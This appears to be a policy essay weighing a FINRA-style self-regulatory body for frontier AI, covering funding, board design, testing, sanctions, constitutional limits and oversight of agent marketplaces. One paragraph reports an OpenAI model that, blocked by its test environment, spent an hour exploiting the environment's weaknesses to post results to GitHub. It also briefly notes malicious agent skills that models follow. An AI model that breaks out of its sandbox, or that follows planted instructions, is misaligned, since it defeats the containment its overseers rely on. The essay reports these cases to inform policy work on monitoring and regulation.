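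Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hadn't published it, and it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it or how large a role the SEC would have. By mid-September, AI had dominated a congressional hearing at which Bessent testified, and both parties had expressed anxiety about the technology, as Williams (2026) reports in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*.

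The White House produced something looser that month. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding.

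In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. The task force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may permit the industry to set up an SRO for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Permitting an SRO is much weaker than making membership compulsory, as it is for FINRA.

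By December, financial SROs were also extending their work to AI. The Long-Term Stock Exchange filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, and FINRA told brokers to tighten their controls on the technology.

### FINRA's funding and supervision

Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's. More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong, because a firm can't trade securities for customers without joining.

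FINRA writes the rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and the supervision of employees. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite the rules itself. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

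In July, FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The public majority dates from reforms made after the NASD failed to act on Nasdaq's missing eighths. FINRA has now asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). If the SEC agrees, FINRA, the usual model for an AI regulator, will lose one of its main protections against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees.

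FINRA's record is mixed even with a public majority on its board. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, as saying that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations." FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors. In the first year it had this power, it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding offenders, but it used public records that others can check.

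### How the AI version would work

Hassabis's essay leaves many details open, and Thomas's July article fills in more of them than any other proposal. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a third design in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

| | Hassabis | Thomas (July) | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies with "frontier" models, as defined by the body's own benchmarks | Any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations | Frontier companies |
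| Who pays | The leading AI companies | Providers of computing power, who pass the cost on | Neutral funders for the standards, industry for shared testing tools |
| Who tests | The body, with government agencies and laboratories | The body's own staff | Public-interest institutions such as RAND, a research organization |
| When | About 30 days before release | Before use, including use inside the company, with audits afterwards | Continuously, because models change |
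| Who governs | Independent experts, open-source representatives and presumably companies | A board with an independent majority | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |

Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Someone would have to decide when the tests had proved effective, and companies that disliked their results would have reason to say the tests hadn't. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary submissions but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

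Thomas would make membership compulsory by law. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the agreed standards.

Under Thomas's proposal, a committee with an independent majority would nominate each independent board member. The nominee would then need majorities among both the industry members and the sitting independents, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Independents would outnumber industry members by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. The law would have to provide separately for the first appointments, since no independents would be on the board yet.

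A hypothetical case in Thomas's April article shows how the sanctions might work. A company's model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk, so the company has to run further safety tests and submit the results. If it releases the model without completing these steps, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. In the July version, the SRO would mostly handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The government would concentrate on major violations that justify suspending a released model or imposing a large fine.

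The supervising agency would approve the SRO's budget and all of its rules. It could also require the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Bessent's plan reportedly gives this job to the SEC, which knows how to supervise SROs but can't evaluate a model for biological or hacking risks. Thomas prefers to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

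### Would it enforce its rules?

The design does well on independent detection if testers are guaranteed access. Companies currently decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would combine access and funding in multi-year agreements so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. The inspectors Thomas proposes would also audit training and the monitoring of models in use.

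Somebody still has to check the testers. In his April article, Thomas objects to a rival proposal in which government-appointed experts license private auditors, because the experts would have to repeat the auditors' work to know whether it was good. The Gujarat experiment suggests that repeating a sample of the audits could be enough, although the experiment made other changes too. But airborne particles are easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so early results deserve only provisional confidence.

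The proposal is weaker on sanctions. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and a review delays it by 30 days. Skipping the review brings in up to $300 million, so a $50 million fine wouldn't deter a company even if the SRO caught every violation. A 60-day suspension would cost the company $600 million. The cost of a suspension also rises with the model's popularity, while a fixed fine stays the same. But an SRO with perhaps a dozen members might hesitate to suspend a model that millions of people use, and the government might press it not to.

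The government backstop is strong in principle, because the supervisor could punish the companies directly as well as the SRO. This resembles the threat in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, which works only if the government can carry it out. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in another framework, under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway.

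Versions of the proposal differ in how they would fund the SRO. If 12 companies paid equal shares, each would supply about 8% of the budget, compared with 0.03% for each of 3,000 brokers. A company that could stop paying would therefore have far more influence over the SRO than a broker has over FINRA. Thomas's charge on computing power avoids this, and the law would set upper and lower limits on the rate. If the SRO employed 200 engineers at about $1 million each, a charge of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would cover their pay. But the charge is itself a volume fee, so the SRO's income would grow with the use of AI. The supervisor's control of the budget should limit any temptation to encourage that growth.

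Shared losses are the hardest condition to judge. A disaster at one AI company could lead to strict rules for all of them, as nuclear companies feared after Three Mile Island. But AI companies also gain customers when a rival has problems. One proposal that Thomas describes would deliberately create a shared loss. Companies that joined a private governing body would receive protection from lawsuits, and all of them could lose it if one member's lapse led the government to revoke the body's certificate. Until then, though, the protection would reduce the share of harm each company bears.

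### Supporters and critics

The case for an SRO rests largely on speed and pay. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. An SRO could also update a test immediately and let the government review the change afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that members' fees could pay for testers and equipment without annual votes in Congress. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, making industry bodies a likely source of AI rules in the near term.

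Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public regulator the same freedom over pay and procedure, but replies that it never has. Congress has, however, repeatedly created SROs with that freedom. His argument rests on Congress's past practice, so it would be much weaker if Congress made an exception for AI.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, isn't among the supporters Kahn names. Amodei had earlier called for regulation in a newspaper article, though that doesn't settle whether the regulator should be public or private. In response to the article, Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warned that industry leaders might write a weak federal standard that overrides state laws.

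Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it (Steele, 2026). He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would keep few newcomers out. This argument is persuasive for frontier developers, but much less so for small businesses that build or host agents.

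Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping all industry money out of the process that defines "safe", while letting companies pay for shared testing tools.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that an AI SRO wouldn't stay private. The 1934 law that created the SEC left exchanges mostly to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door. After a series of failures, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and self-regulation became slower and more like government. Cato therefore favors several specialized bodies, such as one for hacking risks and one for biological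 risks, each under an agency that already works in that field.

Competition among these bodies might produce better tests, but it would also let developers look for the most lenient body. Cato acknowledges this danger, and its remedies include setting a common minimum standard and having one body audit another. Assigning evaluators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would remove the developer's choice.

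### Constitutional objections

US courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organizations. A private body may help regulate if public officials keep the final authority, so Thomas would have the supervising agency approve every rule and let it enforce the rules itself. Cato points out that each added layer of approval removes some of the speed that justified using a self-regulatory organization.

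In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can end a broker's business. An order to keep a model off the market could be comparably serious, so courts might require a similar review. Releasing the model during that review could cause the harm the order was meant to prevent, while holding it back could cost the developer months of sales if the SRO turns out to be wrong. Cato suggests fixed deadlines and a law that specifies when a model may stay in use with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

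A more basic objection is about who appoints the regulators. The Constitution requires that officials who wield executive power be appointed by the president, usually with the Senate's consent, or by others whom Congress authorizes. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such appointments, which would make both FINRA and any AI regulator modeled on it unconstitutional. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in a court case against the SEC.

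Thomas wants an SRO board that the president can't remove, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan sees that independence as the defect. Giving a public agency the final decision on penalties would answer only part of Morgan's objection, which also covers unappointed staff who write rules and conduct examinations. Cato's division of labour would answer more of it, since private bodies would test and advise while a federal agency would decide whether to fine a company or block its model.

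Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents legal scholar Kevin Frazier's paper on the same problem. Frazier thinks existing government systems can't detect the risks of advanced models or judge whether developers have dealt with them. If so, moving all the power to a public agency would solve the constitutional problem but not the technical one.

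These objections matter less when a marketplace removes an agent under its own terms of service, because it is acting as a private business. They would matter more if a law gave a private body the power to order the removal.

### What tests before release would miss

A test before release can reveal that a model tends to deceive people or helps with dangerous requests, but it can't identify a customer who will later use a well-behaved model for fraud, or an attacker who will hijack an agent. The malicious skills on ClawHub would have been just as dangerous if every model that read them had passed its tests but still followed their instructions.

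Tests can also miss faults in the model itself. Kahn describes an OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions, including one to post its results on GitHub, which its test environment blocked. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment, then posted the results. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long tasks. The company concluded that a monitor should follow an agent through a whole task, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

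Under Thomas's design, inspectors would audit how member developers monitor their models after release. Businesses outside the SRO would also have some duties, but these concern which models they offer.

| Business | Member of Thomas's SRO? | Main duty under the design |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a frontier model that also sells API access | Yes | Pass tests and submit to audits, including of monitoring |
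| Cloud host or reseller of other companies' models | No | Offer foreign models only if the SRO has certified them |
| Business running an open-weight model | No | Use a registered model and attest that it hasn't weakened the safeguards |
| Agent marketplace that develops no models | No | No specific duty to police the agents it lists |

A cloud company such as AWS could therefore pay the charge on computing power without having to look for fraudulent agents in its marketplace.

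### Who could police agents in use?

FINRA's rules already apply to the firm that uses a technology. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA wants brokerage firms to tighten their controls on AI. A broker that lets an agent handle customers' money can lose its licence, even if another company made the model. Regulating the firm that uses the agent could also work in other licensed professions, but most businesses that run agents have no equivalent regulator.

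Stock exchanges could also set AI safety standards. The standards described in Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year and to report on them publicly. If the examiners check only policies, the examinations could have the same weakness as Responsible Care's audits, which covered procedures instead of emissions. Companies that dislike the standards can also list on another exchange.

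Cato's model of specialized bodies could extend to agent marketplaces, although Cato doesn't propose this. Membership would have to depend on how many agents a business hosts or how much money those agents handle, since a threshold based on training would exclude marketplaces that don't train models. Bouzoukas's proposed duties, including verified publishers, usable records and fast removal, could form the first rulebook. Inspectors would need access to logs and complaints, and permission to list secret test agents.

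A body for agent hosts would resemble FINRA more than the proposed SRO for developers does. Thomas counts the developer SRO's small membership as an advantage, because officials can watch a dozen companies closely, while Bernie Madoff was able to hide a huge fraud among thousands of brokers. Agent hosts could also number in the thousands, so the body would need to choose which ones to inspect. Exempting small hosts would let fraudsters move to them to avoid oversight.

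Card networks deal with a similar problem by making acquirers responsible for all their merchants. API providers could likewise have to pay a charge when total confirmed harm across the hosts they supply exceeds a limit. They would then have reason to vet small hosts that the body never inspects. Thomas's proposal would already bar cloud hosts and resellers from offering uncertified foreign models, and a similar law could bar API providers from serving a marketplace that the body had expelled. Neither rule would apply to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

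Expulsion would also need the backing of a public agency. Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* proposes the electric grid's self-regulation as a model for AI and calls on Congress to create or designate an agency with the technical skill to supervise it. To oversee agent marketplaces, that agency would need to understand fraud as well as AI, so the skills CAISI uses to test models for biological or hacking risks would cover only part of the job.

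A membership fee could push ClawHub, a free registry that collects no fees, to close or move abroad. Exempting it from the rules would leave out the registry with the best-documented problem. Funding the body through a charge on computing power would let free registries join without paying, because the companies whose computers run the agents would pay instead.
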